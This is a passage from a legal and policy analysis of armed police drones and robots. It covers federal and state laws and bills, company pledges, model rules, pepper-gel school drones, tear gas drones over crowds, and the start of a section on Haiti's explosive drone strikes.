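Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 prohibits anyone from operating a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" unless the head of the FAA authorizes it. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000. The section, which appears as a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, uses a criminal statute's definition of a dangerous weapon. The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) summarizes that definition as any item that is used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious bodily injury.

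The ban almost certainly covers police, because it applies to "a person" and has no exception for law enforcement. Even if a government agency isn't a person, the officer at the controls is. Guariglia said he didn't see how police could legally arm drones, according to 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*. Members of Congress who want police to have armed drones seem to agree that current law doesn't allow them, since they have introduced a bill that would let the FAA approve them.

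The ban does not cover ground robots because they aren't aircraft, so it did not apply when police in Hiram and Lubbock used their robots after it took effect.

It is less clear whether the ban covers less-lethal weapons. That depends on what the weapon can readily do to someone. A gun or an explosive charge is obviously dangerous in the statute's sense. Pepper gel probably isn't, so the ban may not cover the drones that now carry it in some schools. A Taser is somewhere in between.

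The FAA's power to grant exceptions could matter more than any of this. Section 363 sets no criteria for an authorization and requires no hearing or public notice. The FAA's 2019 warning gives an email address for requests. Guariglia pointed out to 404 Media that the FAA has already relaxed its rule on keeping drones in sight. A future administrator could loosen the weapons ban the same way, without asking Congress, although approving a weapon would be much more controversial than approving a longer flight.

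The penalty is modest for a police department. Each of Massachusetts's two robot dogs cost ten times the maximum fine. The money would go to the federal government, so a person injured by an armed drone would receive nothing under section 363.

### A bill to let police arm drones

In May 2025, Representative Troy Nehls of Texas and ten cosponsors introduced the *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill reaffirms section 363 but would create an exception to it. Within two months of enactment, the FAA would have to start a pilot program for police drones with "nonlethal" weapons. The program would examine the weapons, develop training and safety procedures, and assess how well the drones work indoors against an active shooter.

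Under the bill's narrow definition of an active shooter event, someone must be killing people, or trying to, with a gun or explosives, and must remain a threat to life unless police use force immediately. A barricaded man who had been quiet for an hour wouldn't qualify.

The bill's definition of a nonlethal weapon is much looser and is based on purpose. The weapon must be "explicitly designed and primarily employed" to incapacitate people while minimizing deaths and permanent injuries, and its effects must be intended to be reversible. Under the bill, a nonlethal weapon may also meet the federal definition of a dangerous weapon, so the drafters evidently accepted that these drones might carry something capable of killing.

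Within three months of the pilot program's end, the FAA would have to send a House committee a report that includes a plan for granting police permission. Within another 60 days, it would have to begin writing a rule for approving such drones, even if they had performed badly in every test. It could still write a strict rule or turn down individual requests.

Senator Jim Justice's office has announced a Senate version, the De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026. It gives a Taser as an example of a permitted weapon, mentions hostage events as well as active shooters, and would require a streamlined approval process for SWAT teams. Justice said the drones would protect officers "without ever needing to use deadly force." This claim is too strong, because a Taser can miss and leave officers facing the same gunman. The House bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to *H.R.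 3598 (119th) Bill Overview* on PolicySoup, a bill-tracking site.

### North Dakota

North Dakota has gone further than most states in regulating armed police machines, though its law began as a 2015 bill to make police get a warrant before searching for evidence with a drone. The first draft also banned all weapons on drones. An amendment narrowed the ban to lethal weapons, which left police free to arm drones with rubber bullets, Tasers and pepper spray, as Route Fifty's *North Dakota* (2015) explains. In 2019, eight legislators tried to extend the ban to "less lethal, or nonlethal" weapons with the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1231*, but it didn't become law.

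In 2025, Representative Jared Hendrix tried again with a bill that also covered robots. His first draft addressed ordinary police work and would have stopped police from using drones or robots to manage traffic or negotiate with hostage takers. Police objected strongly. The North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025) include testimony from a Bismarck sergeant that getting a warrant in an emergency often takes two to three hours. A sheriff's sergeant from Jamestown wrote that a damaged robot, unlike a dead officer, can be replaced.

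Hendrix also brought the committee a rewrite that would have let police use deadly force by drone or robot only if it was immediately necessary to prevent an imminent death or serious injury and no reasonable alternative existed. A supervising officer would have had to approve it unless the emergency made that unreasonable. The department would have had to report the incident to the attorney general within 24 hours and name everyone involved in the decision, and officers who broke the rules would have been liable for damages. The committee set this aside and voted 12–0 to extend the existing drone law to robots.

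The North Dakota House sent the Senate a bill that barred lethal weapons on both drones and robots, according to a draft from the state's Legislative Assembly. The Senate added an exception for robots. Both chambers passed the amended bill with no votes against it, and the governor signed it on April 28, 2025, according to Open States' *HB 1613*.

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1613* (2025) still bars police from putting a lethal weapon on a drone. They may use one on a robot if a person controls the weapon remotely and software can't activate it. The purpose must be to deal with a dangerous object or to prevent an "imminent and substantial risk" of death or serious injury when an officer could lawfully use lethal force. Police may use less-lethal weapons on both drones and robots under the same remote-control condition. Before authorizing any force, a department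 must adopt a policy that identifies who may approve it.

North Dakota therefore expressly allows what San Francisco refused to. The Dallas charge would probably have been legal there if Johnson was an imminent threat.

However, the law's definitions may leave gaps. The law defines a "robot" as a machine that operates at least partly "without real-time human control." Borchardt controlled everything the bomb-disposal robot in Dallas did, so it might not be a robot under this law, and the limits on lethal weapons might not apply to it. A court could avoid this odd result by relying on the next sentence, which includes systems "capable of using force," but that sentence may also cover only machines that use force independently. The law also defines a lethal weapon as one "designed to cause serious bodily injury or death." A breaching charge isn't designed to hurt anyone, but it is too dangerous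 to meet the definition of a less-lethal weapon, so the law's weapon rules may not cover it at all.

The act also states no penalty. A department that uses a robot with a lethal weapon must document that it met the requirements, and people with an interest in the records can request them. Hendrix's proposed 24-hour report and provision on damages would have strengthened the law, but the final act includes neither.

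### State bans on armed drones

Other states have simpler bans, mostly on drones. In 2017, five states banned weaponized drones (Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Vermont and Wisconsin), and Maine and Virginia prohibited police from using armed ones, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures list reported by the trade news site DroneLife (2017). Legislatures may have amended these statutes since, as North Dakota did, so the list may not match current law.

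State penalties can be heavier than the federal one. Oregon's law made operating a weaponized drone a class A misdemeanor, according to NACDL's *DDIC*, a collection of drone laws from a national association of criminal defense lawyers. Montana more narrowly barred local police from receiving armored or weaponized drones from the federal government, as DroneLife (2015) reported. That ban doesn't stop a department from buying a drone commercially and attaching a weapon to it.

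Maine shows that a drone ban can leave ground robots largely unrestricted. Its law bans weaponized drones and requires police to get a local governing body's approval before buying any drone, according to the Tenth Amendment Center, a group that campaigns for limits on federal power. The ban was already law when Maine's state police used ground robots to deliver explosive charges in Dixmont in 2018 and in Hiram in 2020. A drone carrying the same charge would have fallen under the state ban and, by 2020, the federal one.

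### California's vetoed bill

In 2024, California nearly banned all armed robots. Assemblywoman Akilah Weber wrote the bill, AB 2681, and Boston Dynamics sponsored it. Weber was mainly concerned about members of the public mounting guns on cheap drones and robots for viral videos. She also argued that images of armed robots hurt robotics companies, which helps explain Boston Dynamics' support.

The Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2681* (2024), a staff analysis of the version of the bill the committee heard that June, describes a broad ban on making, modifying, selling, transferring or operating armed drones and ground robots. The bill's definition of a weapon included stun guns and chemical irritants. Police could use an armed machine to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when there was an imminent, deadly threat to human life. They could not use one against a person, and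 the analysis concluded that a killing like the one in Dallas would be illegal. A breaching charge against a door, as in Hiram, might have been legal if the threat was imminent enough.

The staff worried about side effects, including that the bill might outlaw BattleBots, a contest between remote-controlled robots armed with weapons such as flamethrowers. According to CalMatters' *AB 2681*, the final version exempted supervised robot competitions without firearms and cut the fine from $1,000–$5,000 to $100–$2,000. A fine that small probably wouldn't deter a police department, though it might deter a hobbyist.

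No legislator voted against the bill. Audacy's *Gov. Newsom vetoes killer drone ban bill* reports that police groups objected only at the last minute. Weber told reporters she felt "blindsided," according to DroneXL.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 22. In *AB 2681 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that he supported "common sense restrictions" but thought the bill would prohibit beneficial police work. His example was a remotely operated robot that uses less-lethal force to drive an armed, barricaded suspect into the open, much as police had done in Lubbock.

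This is a reasonable objection to the ban on gas, but it doesn't justify letting police kill with a robot. Newsom didn't defend that, and an exception for irritants would have met his objection while keeping the rest of the ban. ACLU California Action (2024) responded by condemning "remote-controlled killing machines," which Newsom hadn't argued for. The phrase was a fair description of the outcome, though, since the veto kept lethal ground robots legal under state law wherever a local governing body approves them under AB 481.

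Weber, by then State Senator Weber Pierson, introduced a new bill in 2025, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 93* (2025). This time the bill exempted any federal, state or local employee acting within the scope of their job. It also stated that it did not "sanction, authorize, prohibit, or regulate" what governments do with robots. It dropped the ban on making and selling armed robots and kept only the ban on operating them.

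The exemption addressed the governor's objection by leaving police out of the bill entirely, but it turned a routine committee hearing that April into a sharp debate about police power and racial justice, according to the Daily Journal's *'Killer robots' bill debate turns tense over exception for police* (2025). The bill passed that committee, but another committee held it in May, and it died in February 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 93*.

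### Bills in Massachusetts, New York and Montana

Bills in other states also differ on whether to exempt police. A Massachusetts bill would ban weaponized robots, with exceptions for defense contractors and police bomb squads, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. Gizmodo listed the bomb squad exception among the bill's limitations. It is a limitation unless it covers only work on suspected explosives, because bomb squads supplied the robots in Bristol, Dixmont and Lubbock. Unlike most of the other bills, the Massachusetts bill would also require police to get a warrant before sending a robot onto private property, except in an emergency. The ACLU of Massachusetts, which supports the bill, adds that the public could get information about police robots under the state's records law.

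New York legislators have proposed two bills to restrict armed robots. The Responsible Robotics Act, S3133, would ban selling, transferring or modifying robots and drones with mounted weapons. *New York law to ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes it as a ban for civilians. An earlier bill, S6418, would have barred police from using weaponized robots or unarmed robots that could injure someone, and from using robots for surveillance (Tenth Amendment Center, 2022). It covered machines operated by either a computer or a person, which avoided North Dakota's problem with definitions.

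A Montana proposal would apply to everyone, including local police, according to Popular Science.

In March 2021, New York City Councilmember Ben Kallos proposed a fifteen-line bill that applied only to the city's police. It would have prohibited them from using, or threatening to use, a robot armed with any weapon. A second clause covered unarmed robots used in a way substantially likely to cause death or serious injury, which would have included pinning a man by the chest. Wood, in *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*, called it probably the first American law on armed police robots. That may be right for ground robots, but North Dakota had legislated on armed police drones six years earlier.

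### The New Orleans drone manual

Most departments have no such statute, so their manual may contain the only written rules on weapons. The New Orleans police changed their manual twice in about ten days.

404 Media reconstructed the sequence of events. Under the February 2024 manual, drones "shall not be equipped with weapons of any kind." In April 2026, while the department was seeking money for more drones, a council member asked whether any drones in the French Quarter were armed, and a police captain said no. On June 24, the council voted 4–3 to fund the expansion. Around that time, the department's website had a new version of the manual, dated June 21, that allowed weapons on drones with the police superintendent's written approval.

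A local activist group, Eye on Surveillance, noticed the change and began calling council members. The June version disappeared on June 30. Its replacement, dated July 1, bans "weapons or hazardous materials of any kind."

The department said that the earlier versions were drafts for review and that it "will not be equipping drones with weapons." It didn't answer questions about how or why it had published a draft. The explanation is plausible, since police departments do circulate drafts, but the 2024 manual already had a flat ban, so somebody must have replaced it with a permission. 404 Media suggests that the draft may show what police privately want. It's also possible that one employee just copied a clause from another department's manual. No public evidence shows which explanation is right.

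Even with the superintendent's signature, Section 363 would have required FAA authorization for a dangerous weapon, so the draft mattered most for pepper spray and similar weapons that may fall outside the federal ban. The July wording closes much of that gap, at least for drones, but it is part of the department's own manual, which police can rewrite as quickly as they did in June. The council could make the ban more durable by passing it as an ordinance. With a 4–3 vote, it could also have made the money conditional on an ordinance.

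### What companies have promised

New Orleans buys its drones from Skydio, an American manufacturer that sells to many police departments. In 2020, Skydio wrote that "we will not put weapons on our drones" and that it would oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. In a podcast interview on June 15, 2026, its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had "gotten some things wrong" and that it wasn't Skydio's place to tell customers what they could do. He thinks the people risking their lives should decide.

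EFF took this as a signal that Skydio won't restrict how customers use its drones. The worry is reasonable, but the interviewer had asked about the military, and Bry did not announce that Skydio would arm police drones. Read literally, the 2020 promise covered only what Skydio would do to its drones, not what a buyer might do to them later. Bry complained that people inside and outside the company had taken it to mean more.

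Boston Dynamics and several other robot makers made a similar promise in 2022, after a video of a rifle bolted to a robot dog went viral. In an open letter, they pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose robots, with exceptions for military uses, according to the Senate Committee on Public Safety. The limit to general-purpose robots matters because the robot that killed Johnson was a specialized bomb-disposal machine.

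A pledge can bind the company that makes it, but only until the company abandons it. A manufacturer can also write the promise into its sales contracts, so that a police department that arms a robot loses repairs, software updates or future orders. That gives the department a reason to comply. But it is normally up to the manufacturer to enforce the contract, and it may not want to punish a good customer. A person whom police injure with the robot is not a party to the contract and would usually have no claim under it.

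Pledges don't bind rival manufacturers that never signed them or people who buy robots secondhand. They also do little to stop police from improvising, as they did in Dallas and Sacramento. Companies might prevent some of this with technical locks. AB 2681's drafters at least expected someone to try, since the bill exempted developers working on ways to detect or prevent unauthorized weapons on robots.

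Boston Dynamics seems to have understood these limits, since it later sponsored a law that would have bound its competitors and customers as well. Doing so was in its commercial interest, but a law was also the right remedy, because a pledge binds only those willing to keep it.

### Model rules

In June 2026, *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026) set out EFF's call for a law that stops police from using drones or ground robots to cause any bodily harm, including with pepper spray, Tasers, rubber bullets or a deliberate collision. EFF also said that cities and states should not buy armed models. Guariglia argued that copying San Francisco's ban would not be enough, because it covers only deadly force by robots.

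The Policing Project's model rules also cover both kinds of machine and both levels of force. The table compares these proposals with the main laws, bills and promises.

| Rule | Machines | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Main exceptions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 363 (federal, 2018) | Drones | Weapons readily capable of causing death or serious injury | Everyone, almost certainly including police | FAA authorization | Civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation |
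| North Dakota law (2025) | Drones and at least partly autonomous robots | Lethal weapons; any weapon that software can activate | Police | Remotely controlled lethal weapons on robots in limited cases; remotely controlled less-lethal weapons | No stated penalty |
| AB 2681 (California, vetoed 2024) | Drones and ground robots | Any weapon, including irritants | Everyone, including police | Defense work and narrow police uses such as bomb disposal | Fine of $100 to $2,000 |
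| SB 93 (California, failed 2026) | Drones and ground robots | Operating a machine with a weapon | Mostly private citizens | Government employees at work, research, robot contests | Fine of $100 to $2,000 |
| New Orleans manual (July 2026) | Drones | Weapons and hazardous materials | New Orleans police | None in the ban itself | Up to the department |
| Robot makers' letter (2022) | General-purpose robots | Weapons | Companies that signed | Military uses | Up to the companies |
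| EFF proposal (June 2026) | Drones and ground robots | Any bodily harm; buying armed models | Police, cities and states | None | Not specified |
| Policing Project model rules | Drones and ground robots | Weapons against people, other uses likely to injure, physical threats | Police | None during the moratorium | Suggests studying an end to some legal immunity |

The two proposals differ mainly in how long the ban should last. EFF opposes arming these machines at all. The Policing Project wants a moratorium, which could last until a task force has studied the products on the market, public opinion in the neighborhoods where police would most likely use the robots, and the safeguards police would need. The task force might also propose removing officers' immunity from lawsuits when they recklessly or negligently injure someone with a robot.

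The Policing Project argues for waiting because police oversight is weak and the law often shields officers from liability, which makes it unreasonably risky to give them a new way to use force. It adds that researchers know too little about how force by robot affects people. In the framework, it also warns supporters of armed robots that if a department tries one without any rules and hurts someone, the backlash could lead police to lose their unarmed search-and-rescue robots too.

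The Policing Project's rules are also better at covering less obvious kinds of force. Outside any intentional use of force, a robot could not deliberately touch a person without consent or block someone's way, except to protect that person during a search and rescue or to keep people away from a hazard. An operator who parked a robot across a doorway to trap a suspect would break this rule, even if he injured nobody and used no weapon.

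Both proposals would bar robots from using gas, and bills of this kind have tended to fail on that point. North Dakota's legislators removed less-lethal weapons from their ban in 2015 and declined to put them back in 2019, and the restriction on such weapons was the only objection in Newsom's veto message. Supporters of less-lethal robots argue that an officer at a safe distance can use an irritant where an officer in the doorway might have used a gun. A legislature persuaded by this could still ban deadly force by robot and allow gas only with a named commander's approval and a public report after each use. That would be weaker than what either group wants, but it would have met Newsom's objection.

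## Drones that spray, shock or ram

A drone with pepper gel is much less dangerous than a robot with a pound of C-4, but police could lawfully use it far more often, because active resistance to arrest can be enough to justify less-lethal force. A department might go ten years without a lawful occasion to use an explosive robot, but could find one for a pepper drone most weeks. Each use risks spraying the wrong person, so the drone could hurt more people in total than the robot, even though the drone rarely does serious harm and the robot usually kills.

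In the United States, companies have promoted these drones mainly for schools, where the danger is as grave as any that police face but nearly everyone in the building is a child.

### Axon's Taser drone

On June 2, 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 students and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon, the maker of the Taser, announced that it was developing a small drone to shock school shooters. A remote operator would decide when to fire. Axon announced the plan although its ethics board of outside experts had voted 8–4 a few weeks earlier against even a limited police trial of Taser drones.

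Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, according to DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) reports that they worried the drones would stun innocent students or be abused by hackers. They also objected to the plan's live camera surveillance. One of the nine was Barry Friedman, the New York University law professor who later co-wrote *Regulating Police Robots*.

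Axon stopped work on the project within days and called this a pause, though DroneXL writes that the company "scrapped" it. Axon has since expanded its drone business by buying Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of small indoor drones for tactical teams, in 2023 and the drone-detection company Dedrone in 2024. Neither purchase put a Taser on a drone, but Axon now owns most of the parts needed to build one that carries it. The company could presumably restart the project quickly if Congress passed the Senate bill that gives a Taser as an example of a permitted drone weapon.

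The board could embarrass Axon but could not stop it, and it had no influence over other companies, one of which took up the idea the following year.

### How Campus Guardian Angel works

Justin Marston and Bill King, a retired Navy SEAL, founded Mithril Defense in Austin, Texas, in 2023. Marston had read about the small drones that Russian and Ukrainian soldiers fly at each other and thought a less-lethal version might have saved lives in Uvalde. The company's system, Campus Guardian Angel, consists of a control room in Austin and drones in charging boxes around a school.

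A response begins when a teacher raises an alarm with a panic button or phone app, or when software monitoring the school's cameras detects a gun. Godby High School in Tallahassee, Florida, has paired the drones with one such program, according to WTXL's *Leon County Schools implements real time threat detection system*. People fly the drones and decide whether to use force.

The team in Austin then opens the school's cameras and a 3D map of the building, and tries to work out whether the alarm is real and where the attacker is. Former 911 dispatchers on the team can speak to the teachers who raised the alarm. Pilots, some recruited from professional drone racing, launch the drones in waves of three from the nearest box. Each drone can fly for 10 to 15 minutes, and local police can watch the video in an app.

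Marston told Central Florida Public Media in *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025) that when a drone finds the attacker, the pilot sounds a siren and orders him through a loudspeaker to drop the gun, lie down and surrender. If the attacker doesn't, Marston said, the pilot covers him in pepper spray, and if he still doesn't stop, rams him with the drone at 50 or 60 mph. The drones also have strobe lights, and some have a metal tip for breaking windows.

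Marston's goals are to respond within five seconds, reach the shooter within 15 and "degrade or incapacitate" him within 60, according to News4JAX's *Florida approves $564K for school‑safety drone program; state spending tops $1M* (2026). At 50 mph, a drone covers about 220 meters in the ten seconds between the first two goals, enough to cross most schools. Flying there in time is therefore probably easier than finding out in about five seconds whether there is a shooter and which way to fly.

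### What gel, impact and electricity do to people

Marston compares being rammed to being hit with a baseball bat. The drones weigh four to six pounds (The Washington Times, 2025). A four-pound drone at 50 mph carries about 450 joules of energy, and a six-pound drone at 60 mph carries about 980, compared with about 120 for a baseball thrown at 90 mph. The comparison with a ball overstates the harm somewhat, because a plastic drone breaks up on impact and spreads the blow over a larger area. But Marston's comparison with a bat still suggests serious danger, since many police departments treat a deliberate baton strike to the head as deadly force. Ramming a teenager in the head with a drone should count as deadly force too.

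The risk from pepper irritant depends on how the drone delivers it. Gel sticks to what it hits and drifts less than a spray, so it is a sensible choice for a hallway. It can still get into the eyes of someone standing behind the target. Irritants can also trigger asthma attacks, and a high school with 1,700 students probably has a hundred or more with asthma.

Mithril's drones haven't always carried gel, however. Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, describes them as firing pepper balls, projectiles that can do much more damage than gel. In 2004, Boston police killed a college student, Victoria Snelgrove, when they hit her in the eye with a pepper-filled projectile while trying to control a crowd of baseball fans. The Washington Times also lists flash-bang grenades, which can burn people and damage their hearing. A legislator who approves "pepper drones" should therefore find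 out exactly what the company will load into them.

A Taser has different risks. The shock makes a person's muscles seize, so he falls without catching himself and may hit his head. Darts fired downward from a drone are also more likely to strike the face or neck, where officers are taught not to aim. Mithril's drones don't carry Tasers. Yona reports in *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?* that there was allegedly discussion of adding Tasers and pellet guns, but that a school refused because they might hit the wrong person.

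### The schools and the money

According to news reports in July 2026, the drones were planned for nine schools: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. Georgia had not finished choosing its schools. The Colorado school, a new charter school called John Adams Academy, was paying for its own program.

Florida was furthest along. It committed $557,000 to the program in 2025, and that November the Florida Department of Education's *Guardian Angel Drone Pilot Program Launches in Three Florida School Districts* (2025) named the districts as Broward, Leon and Volusia. (News4JAX lists Brevard instead of Broward, presumably by mistake.) The first school to get drones was Deltona High School in Volusia County, where the company planned to install 39. As students returned for the 2026 school year, workers had installed drones or were finishing the installation at high schools in all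 three counties, according to WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*.

By then Florida had approved another $564,500, though the first drones had not yet been in schools for a full school year. Georgia's legislature approved about half a million dollars as part of the state budget. Representative Matt Dubnik, who chairs the House subcommittee on education spending, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that hundreds of legislators agreed with him about the drones when they voted for the budget. That vote is a weak form of consent, because a legislator who disliked the drones would have had to vote against the whole budget. One mother in the Atlanta area learned from the television news that her child's school might get them. California's AB 481 would have required a public hearing before local police could get such drones.

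### Who authorizes the force

The pilot works for a private company and may be a thousand miles from the school. The nearest sheriff's deputy may be several minutes away. Reports conflict on who decides to use force. In November 2025, The Washington Times reported that only a sworn officer of the school district could authorize it. In April 2026, DroneXL, summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that Mithril's pilots reserve the right to act independently during an attack, though Marston said the company defers to police in most cases. Mithril may have changed its rule in between, or its rules may differ by district.

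The most detailed public document supports the second account. Campus Guardian Angel's *Master Security Services Agreement* (2025) is an unsigned draft contract with the school district in Boerne, Texas, which has hosted tests of the drones. Under the draft, the company's control room would try to confirm the threat and launch the drones if, in its "professional judgment," this was appropriate. The company alone would direct its staff. Pilots could ram someone if this was "deemed a reasonable use of force" in the circumstances, but the draft doesn't specify who would decide that. No clause requires a sworn officer's approval.

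The draft is also inconsistent about launching. One sentence requires the control room to judge whether to launch, but a later sentence in the same clause says the control room "shall deploy" on receiving a distress alarm. Under the second sentence, every false alarm would send drones into a hallway. When using force, the pilots would have to follow unspecified "Use of Force guidelines" and "accepted standards in the security industry." There is no single set of such standards, and the usual rules are written for guards who are in the building.

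Putting too much weight on this document would be unfair, because it still contains the drafters' notes to themselves, and The Texas Tribune's *Photos* reported in March 2026 that Boerne had no agreement to install the system. Florida's contracts may be clearer, but the state's announcement describes the drones as a way to distract shooters and send video to officers. It doesn't mention pepper, ramming or who approves them.

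Florida law doesn't clearly give the drone pilots special authority to use force. It lets certified "guardians," who are armed school employees or guards, act as law enforcement, but only as far as necessary to prevent or stop an attack. Nothing in the announcement makes the pilots guardians, so their authority to use force probably comes from the right of any private person to defend others from an imminent attack.

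That right would easily cover spraying someone who is shooting at students, but not everything a police officer could do with the same spray. Suppose a boy drops his gun but refuses to lie down. An officer might lawfully use pepper spray to arrest him, but a private pilot defending others has much less justification once the boy has no weapon within reach. Marston's sequence, in which pepper spray follows a failure to surrender, is closer to the police rule. The pilots need a written rule that fits their own authority.

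Requiring a sworn officer to approve each use would be safest in principle, but it could defeat the purpose of the system if no officer could be reached. A sheriff could instead approve one situation in advance, such as when the pilot can see a person firing at people, and require live approval for everything else. The contract should name the officers who can give live approval. These rules would not settle who pays if a pilot makes a mistake, and Marston acknowledged to DroneLife in 2025 that many legal questions about liability were still open.

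### The first two minutes

The argument for the drones is that they could respond faster than police. Marston says that most of the shooting happens in the first 120 seconds, while police usually take minutes to arrive. Even a drone that only made a gunman duck and wipe his eyes might give a class time to lock its door. Dubnik adds that some schools have no police officer on campus.

The drones also cost less than an officer. Marguerite Roza, who studies education finance at Georgetown University, told The Washington Times that the system appeared to cost about $20 per student per year, compared with $220 for a full-time officer. Her figure for the drones looks too low, because the company usually charges about $8 per student per month, or $96 a year, but that is still less than half the cost of an officer. Officers can also break up fights and get to know students, and Marston says schools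 with drones will still need them. He compares the drones to sprinklers, which schools install in addition to holding fire drills.

The 15-second goal counts from the alarm. If a teacher takes 40 seconds to realize what the noise is and reach a button, a drone that meets the goal arrives 55 seconds after the first shot. That would still be faster than most police responses, but almost half of Marston's 120 seconds would have passed.

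Closed doors are a more basic problem, because the drones can't get through one unless a person opens it, though they can break a window that has no protective film. Schools teach staff to shut and lock doors during an attack, so a well-run lockdown could also shut out the drones. Laura Carno, who trains teachers to use firearms, raised this problem with The Washington Times and cited Uvalde as an attack behind a locked door. A Texas House committee concluded that the classroom door there probably wasn't locked, but a closed door would have stopped a drone either way. The gunman spent about five minutes outside with a rifle before he entered the school, and a drone launched then might have delayed him. Once he was in the classroom, it would probably have had to come through a window and into a room with children in it.

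Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad about another problem. Several teachers may press their buttons at once, and the gunman may have moved by the time anyone has sorted out the locations. The company replies that its staff can talk to those teachers directly. This should help if the teachers can see anything and dare to speak.

### Bystanders, return fire and mistaken targets

Curtis Lavarello, who runs a school security consultancy, worries that a pilot might attack a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the shooter. Florida's armed guardians make mistaken identity more likely. A pilot who sees an adult in ordinary clothes running down a hallway with a pistol may be looking at the attacker or at a guardian trying to stop him, and ramming the guardian could lead to deaths.

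In principle, a remote pilot is well placed to avoid this mistake, because he is in no danger himself and can hover, give an order and see what the person does. But the company promises to confront a shooter within 15 seconds because the students are in danger, and that puts the pilot under the same time pressure as an officer. He may also be unable to change his mind in time, because a drone at 50 mph can cross a room before a correction takes effect. Most of the delay comes from the equipment and the pilot's reactions, since a signal takes only a few hundredths of a second to travel from Austin to Florida. Moving the pilots closer would therefore save little time, though local pilots might know the building and its staff better.

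The company acknowledges that it could injure students by accident, but argues that a drone is safer than an officer with live ammunition. That is right for a single mistake, because pepper would do a student much less harm than a bullet. The comparison is less clear over many alarms, because a pilot may be more willing to use pepper than an officer is to fire a gun. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by DroneXL, that if force is easy, free of risk and remote, "it's going to be overused."

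Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones wouldn't break up a schoolyard fight but could respond if a student pulled a knife. A knife can kill, so that use is defensible. But it extends a system that legislators funded for mass shootings to a more common kind of incident, in which a teacher might have talked the student into putting the knife down.

Marston isn't worried about return fire. "We are a lump of plastic, we don't matter," he said at a demonstration in Boerne, according to Community Impact's *Boerne ISD hosts drone demonstration to respond to campus intruders* (2026), adding that a pilot whose drone is shot down moves to the next one. The pilot is safe, but a gunman who fires at a small, fast target will mostly miss, and the rounds may go through a classroom wall. The best defense of the tactic is that the gunman would otherwise be aiming at people. But if the hallway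 is full of students when the drone arrives, provoking him to shoot wildly may not help them.

### Demonstrations and tests

Nobody had used the drones against a real shooter by late July 2026. The evidence that they work comes from simulations and demonstrations, most of them run by the company. The company had given 25 demonstrations by March, about half of them in Texas schools, according to The Texas Tribune. In Boerne, pilots flew drones through a high school during the winter break while police officers and actors played out an attack. At a demonstration in Jacksonville, News4JAX filmed a drone striking a dummy.

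These exercises show that a skilled pilot can fly a drone quickly through a building and hit something. They are poor evidence of what would happen with a frightened crowd, a false alarm or a gunman who keeps firing. Carno told The Washington Times that "a killer can continue to shoot through distractions," which an exercise with a dummy can't test.

Marston says the company is working with the University of Florida on an independent study of how much faster drones reach a shooter than officers do. That would be useful, but speed already looks like the strongest part of his case. Florida also plans to review violent incidents and response times at the schools, and to survey parents, students and staff on whether they feel safer. Education Week had counted 13 shootings with injuries or deaths at American schools in 2026 by late May. With so few shootings across more than 100,000 schools, the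 three Florida high schools will most likely have none for the drones to stop, so the review will not show whether the drones work.

A better test would be a series of drills that outsiders design and the pilots don't know about in advance. Some should be false alarms. Others should include locked doors, a guardian in plain clothes and several teachers reporting different locations. The testers should count how often pilots attack the wrong person, as well as how fast the drones arrive. Legislators could have asked for those results before paying for a second year.

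### Tear gas over crowds

In other countries, police and soldiers have already used less-lethal drones on large numbers of people. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana blocked the road at the border with neighboring Punjab and dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching toward Delhi to demand guaranteed crop prices. Farmers flew kites to try to snag the drones. Punjab officials complained that the drones had crossed the border to gas people on Punjab's side, so the Haryana police's authority to use force there was in dispute.

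Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinian protesters along the Gaza border in 2018, and Israeli police did so at the Al-Aqsa mosque compound in Jerusalem in April 2022. Dozens of people were reported hurt in the clashes at Al-Aqsa and at the Indian border, but officers on the ground were also using force against the same crowds. The injury counts don't separate injuries caused by drones from those caused by officers, so they can't show whether gas dropped from the air is more harmful than gas fired from a launcher.

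Dropping canisters from a drone could be more dangerous than firing them from a launcher. A canister dropped from 20 meters lands at roughly 20 meters per second, or about 44 mph, and can hit people on the head. A canister fired from a launcher can also hit someone in the head, often at higher speed, but officers can reduce that risk by aiming away from people, which a drone operator can't do when dropping a canister into a dense crowd.

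Drones also let police drop gas in the middle or at the back of a crowd, which can send people running toward the police line or into each other. Officers behind a barricade usually gas the front, and people can retreat from it. A drone operator who sees the whole crowd from above may still not notice that a gate is locked or that someone has fallen.

Dropping gas on a crowd is also harder to justify for each person it affects. A school drone pilot is trying to find one attacker, but gas reaches both the man throwing stones and the old woman standing next to him. Before ordering it, a commander should have to explain why officers can't deal with the few violent people directly, warn the crowd in a language they understand, and give them a way out and time to leave.

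## Haiti's explosive drones and international human rights law

Since March 2025, the Haitian government's security forces and foreign contractors have flown explosive drones at suspected gang members in and around the capital, Port-au-Prince. The drones killed more than 1,200 people in less than eleven months, which makes this the largest known use of lethal drones in the name of policing. The legality of these strikes depends mainly on international law, because American constitutional law doesn't govern them.

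### What international law allows police to do

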